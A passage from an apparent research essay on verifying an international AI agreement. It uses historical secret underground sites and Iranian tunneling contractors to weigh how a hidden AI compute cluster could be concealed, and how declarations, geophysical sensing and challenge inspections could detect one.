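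The power station was near Tomsk, another Siberian city, so the announcement was a clue to the whole program rather than direct evidence about the mountain at Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union made the announcement to show off a civil achievement, so the clue did not depend on anyone recognizing that a mining company's name was a cover.

Outside specialists who knew where the combine was and what it made could still be wrong about the equipment inside. A 1991 Western account said it had three reactors, probably heavy-water ones, but they were graphite reactors. Inspectors might have the same difficulty estimating how many chips a hidden cluster held.

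Political change ended the secrecy for the general public. In October 1989 the Soviet government announced that it would close all its plutonium production reactors by 2000. The enterprise has kept its name, and *Plant inside the Mountain*, from the state nuclear company Rosatom, now describes the enterprise's work openly.

The three reactors released far more heat than the 150 MW cluster would. A reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so one that made half a tonne a year would release about 1,400 MW. If all three made that much, they would release about 28 times as much heat as the cluster.

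The best guide to the size of Krasnoyarsk-26 may be Project 816, a similar plant that China began digging near Chongqing in 1967. Smithsonian magazine reports that some 60,000 soldiers removed about 1.5 million cubic meters (53 million cubic feet) of material. That is more than three times the volume of the 150 MW example and half that of the 1 GW example. Krasnoyarsk-26 had three reactors and a reprocessing plant, so it was probably on a similar scale.

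Project 816 is an example of secrecy rather than a cover story. *The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing's Mountains*, in The World of Chinese, says the project has only ever had a code name, and no civil explanation from the time of construction is well documented. China abandoned the unfinished plant in 1984.

### The four sites beside the 150 MW example

The table compares the four sites. The Krasnoyarsk-26 volume is a rough guess based on Project 816.

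| Site | How long the explanation lasted | What revealed the truth | Volume compared with the 150 MW example | Power or heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier | About 33 years | Insiders, after the Soviet collapse | 12% | 0.7 MW of power |
| Diefenbunker | About 2 years | A reporter and local witnesses | 11% | Unknown |
| Third tunnel | No time at all | A defector and a chance explosion, then geology | 1.5% | Probably very little |
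| Krasnoyarsk-26 | About 35 years for the public, probably much less for US intelligence | Intelligence work, then political change | Probably over 200% | Thousands of megawatts of heat |

None of the four cases had both a civil cover story that outsiders believed and a site as large as the smaller cluster. The Greenbrier had the most convincing story, but its bunker used less than half a percent of the power the 150 MW example would need. Krasnoyarsk-26 was big enough, but it relied on a closed city rather than a believable story about a mine.

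The equipment at an AI cluster would also provide different clues. The urinals at the Greenbrier, and perhaps the toilets at Carp, were suspicious because both sites were meant for more people than their owners had declared. A cluster needs few people, so an observer would have to look for transformers, pipes and racks. The observer might not be able to rely on large amounts of concrete either, because a cavern in strong rock does not need walls several feet thick.

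### What a list of failures leaves out

These four cases cannot show how often cover stories succeed, because the list includes only those that failed. If no other such sites exist, every cover story eventually failed, but if another 36 are still hidden, nine out of ten have succeeded.

The list also makes cover stories seem shorter-lived than they are. In a made-up example, 100 of them begin in 1960 and each has a 3 percent chance of failing every year. By 1992 about 62 have failed, after an average of 14 years, and the other 38 sites are still hidden. Someone who studied only the 62 failures would expect a cover story to last 14 years, but the true average is 33.

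Project 816 shows that a case missing from the public record can be as large as a plutonium production complex. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010), a group of independent nuclear experts, wrote that China was known to have two such complexes and turned out to have built a third. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction*, the government declassified the site in 2002 or 2003 and opened it to tours in April 2010. If China had kept it closed, many people outside the country might still not know about it.

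Sites that have become tourist attractions, such as the Greenbrier bunker, the Diefenbunker and the third tunnel, are also easier to learn about. Their guides and former staff have preserved details that would be hard to find elsewhere, but anecdotes can become exaggerated with retelling, as the story of the toilets may have been.

Both bunkers were in democracies, where newspapers could publish government secrets over leaders' objections. A reporter in a more closed country might hear the same rumors and never print them. Insiders also talked about the Greenbrier bunker when they thought it no longer mattered. A hidden cluster would be most valuable while an agreement was in force, so its insiders might have a stronger reason to stay silent.

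Someone who thought a secret AI project was dangerous would have a stronger motive to speak than an official who disliked paying for an old bunker. Scher and Thiergart rate intelligence from people, including spies, whistleblowers and accidental leaks, as highly feasible and available in less than a year. The Greenbrier and the third tunnel support their view that such sources are useful, but Gup's source on the Greenbrier came forward about three decades after construction.

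A rival can discover a hidden site without the public learning of it. The Greenbrier's managers wanted to deceive the Soviet Union, but Soviet intelligence could have learned about the bunker without telling anyone. Under an AI agreement, a government could likewise find a hidden cluster and keep quiet to protect its source. The public record would then make the cover story seem more successful than it was.

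The builders had finished or abandoned all of these excavations before outsiders could buy detailed satellite images. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite that could show objects about a meter across, went into orbit in 1999. A researcher today could use satellite images to follow a large excavation from start to finish. Such images would have made Project 816 much harder to hide from the public.

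Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest monitoring network traffic for patterns typical of large training runs, especially at underground sites hidden from cameras. This method would not have applied to a bunker in 1960, and it might not work on a cluster that sends little data outside.

Better satellite images would have made less difference at the Greenbrier. They would have shown a large excavation, which everyone in town could already see, beside a hotel that had announced a new wing. The hotel's explanation was true for part of the excavation.

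## Shared contractors and machines in Iran

One of the better clues at Kumchang-ni was that the crew had also built North Korea's main nuclear complex. That kind of clue is much less useful in Iran, where companies tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, dig metros and water tunnels as well as missile bases. Iran is therefore a hard test of whether analysts can use contracts, machines and workers to tell secret digging from civil digging.

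### Khatam al-Anbiya's civil and military work

The Guards' construction arm, Khatam al-Anbiya Construction Headquarters, dates from 1989. The U.S. Treasury's *Fact Sheet* of June 2010 says it builds highways, tunnels, pipelines and water projects, and also earns money for the Guards' operations.

Much of the I.R.G.C. conglomerate's work is ordinary and public. *Blacklisted I.R.G.C. Conglomerate Will Implement 10 Mega-Projects This Year* (Majidyar, 2017) lists projects that the conglomerate's commander promised to finish that year, including a refinery, two steel factories and a high-speed railroad from Tehran to Isfahan. The ten projects had a budget of $25 billion, and none was obviously military.

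A 2025 sanctions list from the Council of the European Union describes Khatam al-Anbiya's subsidiaries as "heavily involved" in building Fordow, the uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The entry dates the original United Nations listing to June 2010.

One subsidiary, Fater, shows how the two kinds of work can overlap. According to Iran Watch's *Fater Engineering Institute*, Fater reportedly had a contract for the Dez–Ghomroud water tunnel. The UN Security Council said Fater had also dealt with foreign suppliers, probably on behalf of other Khatam al-Anbiya companies. A foreign firm could therefore sell parts to Fater for a real water tunnel without knowing which Guards company would receive them.

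Knowing that a Guards company dug a tunnel in Iran hardly changes the probability that the tunnel is nuclear. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, summarized a January 2010 New York Times report whose sources thought Iran might have thousands of big tunnels, many with no clear purpose. In a made-up example, Iran has 2,000 big tunnels, 20 of them nuclear, and Guards companies dug all 20 and 1,200 of the rest. Learning that a Guards company dug a particular tunnel would then raise the probability that it is nuclear from 1 percent to only 1.6 percent (20/1,220).

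### What the Jihad Nasr investigation found

Like Khatam al-Anbiya, other Iranian contractors do both civil and sensitive work. Iran International's *Jihad Nasr* describes a network that began in 1985, when a state-linked foundation set up construction companies and put wartime engineering battalions in charge of them. Iran International is a London-based broadcaster critical of Iran's government.

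Its reporters identified at least 170 companies in the network and examined nearly 1,500 projects by 37 of them. The network has built hundreds of dams and many of Iran's main water-transfer schemes. Its companies have also dug metro tunnels, laid track and built stations in Tehran and other cities.

The sensitive projects include construction at the Bushehr nuclear power plant and access roads to Fordow and the Saghand uranium mine. These three make up about 0.2 percent of the projects examined. The reporters describe others as security-related, but even 50 such projects would be only about 3 percent of the total. A crew that worked on the Fordow road may never have gone inside the mountain.

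The network has also built data infrastructure for Iran's main mobile phone company. A conglomerate this large has experience with almost everything, so its experience with both tunnels and computers is a weak reason to suspect it of building an underground cluster.

Iran International reports that Amir Ali Hajizadeh, a former commander of the Guards' missile and air force, oversaw two large water-transfer projects, Qomroud and Garmasiri, and a major part of the Tehran metro's expansion. The Guards store many of their missiles in tunnels, and Iran International argues that the overlap was not a coincidence, because missile bases require the same tunneling capacity as metros and water projects.

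That inference about skills is reasonable, but money could explain the overlap just as well. The Guards profit from civil contracts, so they have a reason to put senior officers in charge of the projects whether or not anyone plans to use the equipment elsewhere.

Hajizadeh also imported large tunnel boring machines, "ostensibly" for the metro, and sent technicians abroad to learn how to run them. "Ostensibly" suggests another purpose, but the article does not identify any machine that went to a missile base. The metro is real and needed boring machines, but a finished line does not show where its machines went next, and the trained technicians could work anywhere.

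### European machines for metros and water tunnels

Foreign companies had been selling Iran tunneling equipment for years before the sales became a public dispute. Tunnelbuilder's *Two Wirth EPB Shields for Shiraz Metro* (2003) announced two 6.88-meter-diameter machines to dig a pair of 15-kilometer tunnels. Tunnelbuilder's *NFM Technologies TBMs for Tabriz Metro in Iran* (2006) announced two more machines for a pair of 7-kilometer tunnels.

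At those sizes, the Shiraz tunnels would produce about 1.1 million cubic meters of earth and the Tabriz tunnels about 510,000. Either project would require more digging than the 150 MW example, although the resulting space would be in narrow tubes.

All four boring machines were earth pressure balance models, which support soft ground by keeping the excavated soil under pressure at the front. The Tabriz order was for tunneling through clay with boulders. Engineers can adapt some of these machines for harder ground, but they would be an odd choice for a hall deep inside a mountain. Crews normally blast such halls, so a state could dig one without buying a boring machine.

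A diverted machine would also be missing from its metro project. To match the excavation in the 150 MW example, one of the Shiraz machines would have to bore about 12 kilometers. At an assumed 10 meters a day, that would take more than three years, long enough for someone to ask why work on the metro had stopped. But nobody would notice the machine's absence if the state diverted it after the metro was finished.

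The sales became controversial after September 2009, when Western governments revealed the plant at Fordow. *Iran is shielding nuclear efforts in tunnel mazes* (2010), a New York Times report reprinted by the Star-Bulletin, cited government and private experts as saying that Iran had spent a decade moving more and more of its nuclear program into tunnels and bunkers.

In *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack*, Porter (2010) argued that uncertainty about secret sites helped protect Iran from attack, and disputed that Iran mainly wanted to hide work on a weapon. If Porter is right, Iran would benefit from tunnels that outsiders could see but not explain, and some of the most suspicious ones might contain very little.

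United Against Nuclear Iran, an advocacy group that presses companies to stop doing business in Iran, has published pages about several of the suppliers. It says the Times report cited Herrenknecht, a German manufacturer, as a key source of the machines. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and companies, quotes a 2015 Deutsche Welle report that Herrenknecht sold Iran equipment worth €10 million to €15 million a year before sanctions. The company's owner hoped to return to Iran to supply civil projects, including a new Tehran subway line.

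UANI's *Aker Wirth*, a page on another German manufacturer, cites a 2008 magazine article for the claim that the company sold boring equipment for a water project managed by the Guards. If the claim is true, a European company had a military customer, but the sale does not show that the customer used the equipment for anything except water.

### The Ceresola contract

*Iran's European Helpers* (2010), an opinion article by Mark Dubowitz and Benjamin Weinthal in Wall Street Journal Europe, made the most specific accusation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that campaigns for a tougher policy on Iran, also published the article. Dubowitz and Weinthal had obtained written confirmation of a contract worth more than €1 billion for Ceresola TLS, a Swiss company, to provide tunneling technology for an Iranian metro line.

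The customer was Rahab Engineering Establishment in Tehran. Dubowitz and Weinthal suspected that it was the same company as Rahab Engineering Institute, which the UN had sanctioned that June. According to the text reprinted by the Washington Examiner, they suspected this because the names were similar, Iran had renamed sanctioned companies before, and both businesses had offices on Valiasr Street. A Ceresola manager refused to comment on whether the two companies were the same.

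The address is weaker evidence than it sounds. Tehran's main Valiasr Street is about 18 kilometers long, and Iran Watch's *Rahab Institute* lists the sanctioned company on a Valiasr Street near Azadi Square, several kilometers west of the main one. The two businesses could have shared a building or been on different streets with the same name. The similar names are better evidence, because Rahab Institute was a tunneling and engineering company.

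Official texts confirm only part of the accusation. In February 2010, the U.S. Treasury named Rahab as a Khatam al-Anbiya subsidiary that supported mining and engineering projects. Dubowitz and Weinthal wrote that the UN had listed Rahab among firms involved in "nuclear or ballistic missile activities." But the Council of the European Union lists Rahab under a separate heading, for companies that the Guards own or control, and mentions no nuclear work by Rahab itself.

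The price is also puzzling because it equals at least 67 years of Herrenknecht's sales to Iran at the rate reported by Deutsche Welle. The contract must have covered much more than a few machines, unless the figure was only a hope. Dubowitz and Weinthal did not report that Ceresola had delivered anything.

If their document was genuine, it showed that a Swiss company had agreed to sell tunneling technology to a customer that may well have belonged to the Guards. That could have been a good reason to stop the sale under the sanctions. The fear that Iran would use the technology for a nuclear site was based on who the customer might be and what its sister companies had built.

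Iran's civil explanations are just as hard to judge, as an earlier dispute shows. Arms Control Wonk's *TunnelDiggin' (Iran)* quotes a report in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* about a secret tunnel at Isfahan where Iran would soon produce large amounts of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. An Iranian spokesman called the report baseless and said the roads ministry "builds lots of tunnels."

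That was true, but it did not explain this tunnel. Albright and Burkhard (2025) say in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* that Iran did build tunnels near its Isfahan uranium plant, to protect uranium hexafluoride and equipment and possibly for small-scale work. Der Spiegel seems to have been right about the tunnel but wrong that satellites could not detect it, since the researchers' institute published satellite pictures of the construction in February 2005.

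### A bunker under an apparent sports center

In one reported case, a Guards contractor dug a secret complex beside the official residence of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader until an Israeli strike killed him in February 2026. Anonymous sources told Iran International that the Guards had concealed the complex beneath what appeared to be a sports center (Pourmohsen, 2026, *Sources detail Ali Khamenei bunker with blast-resistant room*).

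Construction began in 2009 and took about a decade. Cars could drive about 30 meters down into the complex, which had a three-level garage, target ranges and two shelters. One shelter contained a blast-resistant room for Khamenei. Tunnels led to nearby streets and to a parking garage near Enghelab Square.

Iran International obtained architectural plans from one source, confirmed with a second that they were genuine, and reviewed construction photographs. This is better evidence than rumor, but outsiders have not publicly inspected the site, and satellite images did not clearly show whether a strike in March 2026 had destroyed it. The account also does not establish whether the site was ever used for sports.

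Former officials had said that Khamenei had no shelter or had opposed building one, so the public explanation seems to have lasted about 17 years, half as long as the one at the Greenbrier. Israel had evidently learned of the complex by March 2026, when the site was among the targets. Iran therefore kept the secret from Israel, which it most needed to deceive, for less time than from the public.

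The supervisor was a better clue to the bunker than the contractor's name. He was one of Khamenei's closest bodyguards and an official in the unit that protected Khamenei, and an ordinary sports center would have little need for such a person on its building site. Khatam al-Anbiya paid for the work and one of its subsidiaries carried it out, but Khatam al-Anbiya could also build an ordinary sports center, so its name alone would not have revealed the bunker.

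### The excavation at Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, or Mount Kolang Gaz La, stands just south of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It contains a small tunnel complex from 2007 and a much larger one that Iran began in late 2020. Outsiders have watched the larger one from the start and still do not know what is inside.

After an explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in the summer of 2020, Iran said it would move sensitive nuclear work underground. Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) quotes Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recalling that Iran said it would "put everything in tunnels, inside a mountain." Iran did not call the Pickaxe Mountain site a mine or a road tunnel, and the dispute has been about which nuclear work it is for.

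Albright and Burkhard expected the new complex to hold a replacement assembly hall. But they thought it had room for more, and they worried most that it could also hold a small, undeclared enrichment plant. Iran had made about 6,000 advanced centrifuges outside IAEA monitoring, so it could probably have supplied a few thousand to a secret site.

An early declaration might have answered the question. Code 3.1 requires Iran to give the IAEA design information for an enrichment plant as soon as it decides to build one, but Iran refuses to apply the rule. According to Albright and Burkhard, an enrichment plant in the mountain would be a serious violation. If the halls held only an assembly line, the legal question would be different.

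*Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, describes satellite images of the new complex that show four entrances, one with water flowing out of it, and a wall around the whole mountain. Changes in the spoil pile and the building materials nearby suggested that by September 2025 crews were finishing the tunnels rather than extending them. The researchers did not think the site had been operating in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear plants, and suggested this might be why it escaped the airstrikes.

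Later images showed Iran protecting the entrances. Iran International's *Possible new fortifications seen at tunnel complex near Natanz, think tank says* (2026) reports that Iran had partly blocked two of them with earth by late April. Earlier in the year, Iran had buried and reinforced the entrances to the 2007 tunnels. It might do this to protect either valuable equipment or empty tunnels that it hoped to use later.

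In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels under the mountain after the June 2025 attacks. L'Orient Today's *Nuclear Iran* notes that Iran may only have been storing surviving equipment. Albright called the transfer "plausible," and his institute had seen regular truck traffic. But the claim came from an intelligence service about a year after the war, even though the excavation was one of the most closely watched in the world.

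In September, Grossi told Bloomberg that there were signs of movement around the site but no concrete information about what was happening there, Ynet reported. IAEA inspectors have never entered the site. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that in October they still lacked access to Iran's key nuclear facilities, which they had not entered since the June 2025 war.

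*Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that the United States did not attack the mountain in 2025 or in the campaign that began in February 2026. On November 2, President Trump said US forces "might have to go after" it. Governments may therefore have to decide whether to bomb a site before anyone has established what it contains.

A running AI cluster in the same tunnels would be much harder to mistake for storage than centrifuges would, because it would need far more power and give off far more heat. Even at 1 kW each, a generous assumption, 3,000 centrifuges would need only 3 MW, one-fiftieth of the power in the 150 MW example. But chips, like centrifuges, can sit unpowered in a tunnel, and satellite pictures of trucks would not show whether they were carrying chips or centrifuges.

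### Whether other states are like Iran

A shared contractor is weak evidence of a secret purpose in Iran because the Guards do so much civil work, but it could be strong evidence elsewhere. Suppose that military companies dig 90 percent of a country's secret sites. If they also dig 60 percent of its large civil tunnels, finding a military company at a project multiplies the odds of a secret purpose by only 1.5. If they dig 2 percent of the civil tunnels, the same finding multiplies the odds by 45.

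North Korea is probably close to the Iranian end of this range, since its army builds so much. Iraq has a newer version of the Iranian arrangement. The U.S. Treasury describes Iraq's Muhandis General Company as a large conglomerate that supports the Popular Mobilization Forces, a group of mostly Shia militias. A military link at an Iraqi building site is therefore less surprising, but this is not evidence that the company digs secret tunnels.

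In Sweden and Norway, by contrast, private companies such as Skanska and Implenia dig metro tunnels and depots under public contracts, so a military engineering unit at a new depot in Stockholm would need an explanation. But a state trying to avoid attention there could hire one of the usual contractors, so their presence would not rule out a hidden data center.

China, one of the states most likely to matter under an AI agreement, is harder to assess. Its largest tunnel builders are state-owned companies that do an enormous amount of civil work, and one of them, China Railway Construction Corporation, grew out of the army's railway corps. A builder's military background would therefore be weak evidence about the purpose of any one tunnel. The involvement of a unit that normally builds missile bases would be stronger evidence, but only if outsiders could identify the unit and knew how often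 it also builds roads.

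## How a doubtful excavation could be checked

Inspectors could settle a dispute like the one over Pickaxe Mountain by entering the site, but several less intrusive steps could narrow the dispute first, starting with paperwork.

### Declaring large excavations in advance

The IAEA already checks nuclear facilities against their plans. An operator fills in a questionnaire about the facility's purpose, capacity and layout, and inspectors visit to confirm that the builders followed the design. *Safeguards for Geological Repositories* (Finch, Baldwin and colleagues, 2011) lists undeclared rooms and tunnels among the things these checks should catch at an underground store for nuclear waste.

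The closest working example is at Onkalo, a store for used reactor fuel in hard rock at Olkiluoto in Finland. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors have used lasers there since 2014. They record each new section of tunnel with a fixed scanner after excavation and add it to a three-dimensional model. Later, they return with a mobile scanner and compare the results with the model to find any changes, such as a new opening or a wall where there used to be a doorway.

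An AI agreement could require the same for large civil excavations. Before digging, a state would submit drawings, a schedule, the volume of each tunnel and hall, and the planned power supply and cooling. Inspectors would compare the declared progress with laser scans and satellite measurements of the spoil. Having volumes for each section would make this check much more precise than an estimate from a project's main dimensions, like the one for Snowy 2.0.

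A duty to declare would also make any hall missing from the drawings a violation, so outsiders would not have to argue about what it was for.

Scans cover only the spaces inspectors can enter. Heikkinen (2021), in *Geophysical methods to detect tunnelling at a geological repository site*, points out that nobody can fully verify a declaration about the surrounding rock. The state would also have to update its drawings whenever the design changed. Heikkinen suggests inspectors might check a repository's design three to six times a year. Older excavations would need declarations too, although their linings may cover any former openings.

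### Questions, interviews and informants

If the site and the drawings disagree, the next step is to ask the state why. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the state would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The most useful questions, such as what each hall is for and how much power it will use, have answers that someone can check. A state that changes its answers, as Libya did over Tarhunah, gives others a reason to ask for a visit.

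A state might refuse to answer questions about an excavation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, and notes that states already presume the worst about such refusals in nuclear disputes.

Interviews could help if inspectors choose the right people. The electrical contractor, for example, knows how much power a hall will receive, while tunnelers may not know what the hall is for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. It also suggests that the home country might oversee interviews with AI researchers to prevent misconduct. However, few people would reveal a state secret in front of an official from their own government.

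Informants therefore need a private channel and somewhere safe to go. The draft agreement would protect contractors and suppliers as well as employees, cancel any secrecy contract that stopped them from reporting a violation, and offer asylum to them and their families. It does not include rewards, because governments might see them as payments for betraying one's country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is more favorable to rewards, citing the US securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

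### What sensors can detect through rock

Sensors can detect digging from much farther away than they can detect a finished hall. *Geophysical Methods To Exclude Undeclared Activities At A Geological Repository* (Okko and Heikkinen, 2021) reports that instruments at Olkiluoto can locate blasts from several kilometers away. The annual reports publish these locations to support the operator's declarations about its digging.

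The same comparison would work well at a civil project. The roughly 2,000 blasts needed for the 150 MW example would average nearly three a day for two years. If the builder had to report every blast, that many extra blasts would be hard to miss. But the instruments would have to be near the site, which normally requires the host's permission.

Seismic monitoring has limits even at close range. At Olkiluoto, traffic, drilling and hammering make so much noise that the monitoring can focus only on blasts. Small earthquakes can cluster along a fracture and look like human activity. According to Heikkinen, monitoring also does not show the shape or size of an excavation.

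To find a finished hall, inspectors need instruments that respond to empty space or metal. Heikkinen gives figures for measurements from inside a tunnel at Olkiluoto.

| Method | What it can detect | Range | Time per 100 m of tunnel | Cost per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-penetrating radar | Walls of hidden spaces | 5–10 m | Half a day | €1,000–2,000 |
| Gravity | Empty space | 30–80 m | 1 hour | €1,000 |
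| Magnetic | Steel supports, digging machines | Tens of meters | 1 hour | €1,000 |
| Seismic reflection | Surfaces of tunnels and fractures | About 100 m | 3–5 days | Over €100,000 |

The ranges are short because the signals weaken quickly. Rock that conducts electricity absorbs radar, and Heikkinen says radar doesn't work through sprayed concrete, which crews routinely apply to tunnel walls.

A gravity survey could help reveal a hidden hall because nothing blocks gravity, but the signal weakens with depth. A compact hall of volume V at depth z reduces gravity at the surface by about GρV/z², where G is the gravitational constant and ρ is the density of the rock. For the 150 MW example at a depth of 800 meters, the reduction is about 13 billionths of normal gravity. A good field instrument can detect a change that small, but natural differences in rock density usually cause larger ones. At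 200 meters, the signal from the same hall would be 16 times as strong.

Seismic surveys from the surface reach deeper, to between 400 and 1,000 meters. Heikkinen estimates that one covering half a square kilometer would take 30 days and cost €500,000 to €1 million. Even so, Okko and Heikkinen conclude that nobody could detect hidden rooms at Olkiluoto from the surface or tell them apart from the declared ones. They also expect many false alarms. The best remedy is to survey the site early, repeat the survey later, and look only at what has changed.

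Okko and Heikkinen think inspectors should rely on other evidence, including visits at short notice. Part of their pessimism applies only to nuclear waste repositories, where inspectors cannot drill into the rock to check a suspicious signal without damaging the barrier around the fuel. At most mines, metros and power stations, a narrow test hole through a wall would do little harm, and inspectors could use sensors to decide where to drill.

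### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A challenge inspection is the most intrusive step because the host has not invited the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 member states in December 2025 according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, lets any member demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

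Under the text reproduced by FAS, the head of the inspecting organization must tell the host which site will be inspected, but can do so as little as 12 hours before the team reaches the country. The host can take up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to let inspectors inside the site, although the team can watch the exits in the meantime. The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours.

No state had used this right by June 2026, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Governments have accused one another of breaking the convention but have not asked for an inspection. An accuser might fear exposing its sources, prompting a demand to inspect its own sites, or being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The rules may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how well they would work if a host tried to obstruct an inspection.

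Visits by arrangement are more common but can also be slow. The OPCW (2026), which carries out inspections under the convention, describes a visit to an undeclared location in Syria. Chemical weapons experts from the fallen Assad government revealed the location in August 2025. The new Syrian authorities cooperated, but the visit had to wait until after January 4, 2026, because the area was not safe. The OPCW asked Syria to leave the undeclared items in place until its team arrived.

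### A visit to a hydropower cavern

Suppose a 1,000 MW hydropower station appears to have half a million cubic meters more underground space than it needs. The operator says the extra halls are for storage and a future extension. Inspectors arrive with the declared drawings and a laser scanner, and they have 84 hours.

Inspectors would scan the halls first, but the scan would add little evidence because the operator already admits that the space exists. They could learn more from the power supply. A station this size might need about 10 MW for its own pumps, cranes and lights, and the transformers that supply them have plates stating their capacity. A 150 MW cluster would need 15 times as much power. At 33,000 volts, its supply would carry about 2,600 amperes in each of three phases, which would require a thick bundle of heavy cables.

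Inspectors would ask to open the switchgear rooms, the transformer hall and the cable tunnels. They would follow every branch between the generators and the grid meter, since a cluster could draw its power there. If a large cable ran through a locked door, they would have good reason to ask for access to the other side.

Cooling equipment is nearly as revealing. If the generators and transformers lose 2 percent of the station's output as heat, they need to shed 20 MW. Water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius could carry this away at about half a cubic meter a second. If the water moves at 2 meters a second, the pipe would be roughly 0.55 meters wide. The cluster would need 3.6 cubic meters a second and, at the same water speed, a pipe about 1.5 meters wide. Inspectors would visit the pump rooms and water intakes, and could strap a flow meter to the outside of any pipe they could not account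 for.

They would also look for halls behind blank walls. If the station has 2 kilometers of tunnel, a gravity survey would take about 20 hours at Heikkinen's rate and cost €20,000. Radar would take ten days and a full seismic survey at least two months, so neither would fit into 84 hours. The team could use the gravity survey to pick the most suspicious stretches, try radar where the rock is bare, and ask for a test hole if doubt remained.

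Cables, pipes and transformers are better evidence than the size of the excavation, because an empty storage hall could have many uses, but very few would need 150 MW of power and cooling. The equipment in such a hall is also hard to remove quickly. At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks. Removing those racks in 108 hours would mean moving 13 an hour past the inspectors at the exits, and the heavy pipes and cables would still be there.

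The same evidence could clear an innocent operator. If the extra halls had only lighting circuits and no large pipes, they could not contain a running cluster of that size.

### When to visit

Inspectors should visit before fit-out, even though they might find only bare rock, as at Kumchang-ni. At that stage they can scan the walls and use radar before crews spray on concrete, and later teams can compare their own scans with the first.

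Inspections would reveal the most during fit-out, when the heavy electrical and cooling equipment arrives. Fit-out takes about a year at Lefdal, so inspectors who came every six months would see it in progress at least once. If they came at random times, averaging one visit a year, they would miss it 37 percent of the time (e⁻¹). Averaging three random visits a year would reduce that to 5 percent (e⁻³). Builders using prefabricated containers could finish faster, and inspectors would then have to come more often.

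Waiting to inspect the site until a cluster is running would be risky. Inspectors would find the cluster more easily then, but it could already have passed the draft agreement's training limit.

Equipment left on site could monitor it for some of the time between visits. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. At a power station, a seal on an empty hall and a meter on its electricity supply would warn inspectors if anyone began fitting out the hall.

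### Secrecy, cost and the number of sites

Governments have long disliked letting foreigners into sensitive sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. The IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until 13 years after its founding.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with secrecy through managed access, which lets the host negotiate what inspectors see. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, or ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random to inspect. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

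An AI agreement could not copy these rules unchanged, because they let the host cover its computers and log them off. Those measures protect secrets at a chemical plant, but inspectors checking for a hidden data center would be looking for the computers themselves. The host could still hide the screens and data as long as inspectors could count the racks.

Inspectors might not need to enter a military hall. If the cables going into it could carry only 2 MW in total, and inspectors could confirm that it had no generator of its own, it could not be running a 150 MW cluster. This would let the army keep its command post or ammunition store secret.

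Inspectors might also be spies, or accidentally leak what they learn. Scher and colleagues propose that both the accuser and the host approve the team, and that the team report only what bears on the agreement. These rules protect the host, but the host could also use its right of approval to reject the most capable inspectors.

Labor is a harder limit to overcome. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as ready to use now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A visit to one cavern would cost very little compared with the roughly $3.9 billion that a 150 MW cluster might cost, but thousands of tunnels and mines might qualify for a visit.

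A size threshold would reduce the number of excavations states had to declare. A threshold of 100,000 cubic meters would exempt the average underground site in Helsinki, but it would still cover almost every metro line and many road tunnels only a kilometer long. A threshold based on floor area in wide halls would be more selective. For example, a rule covering only sites with at least 5,000 square meters of floor in spaces more than 12 meters wide would leave out ordinary train and road tunnels but include the Norsborg depot, the Lefdal mine and the halls of large hydropower stations.

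Any size threshold would miss some clusters. At the density used in the worked examples, 5,000 square meters could hold a 25 MW cluster, or about 17,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a thousand times the 16 that the draft agreement would allow outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have to find clusters below the threshold through chip records and informants.

### What the draft agreements provide

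Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six include challenge inspections, which allow visits to a suspected site. Only one of the eight, by Scher and Thiergart, includes geophysical sensing. The comparison has no category for declaring or inspecting civil excavations, but its categories are broad and might leave out a relevant detail.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most specific rules. A host would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. At three visits per doubtful excavation, that would cover only six or seven sites, so most return visits would have to fall under a separate routine for declared projects.

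The draft also has a serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of its Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would be left with the same satellite pictures as before.

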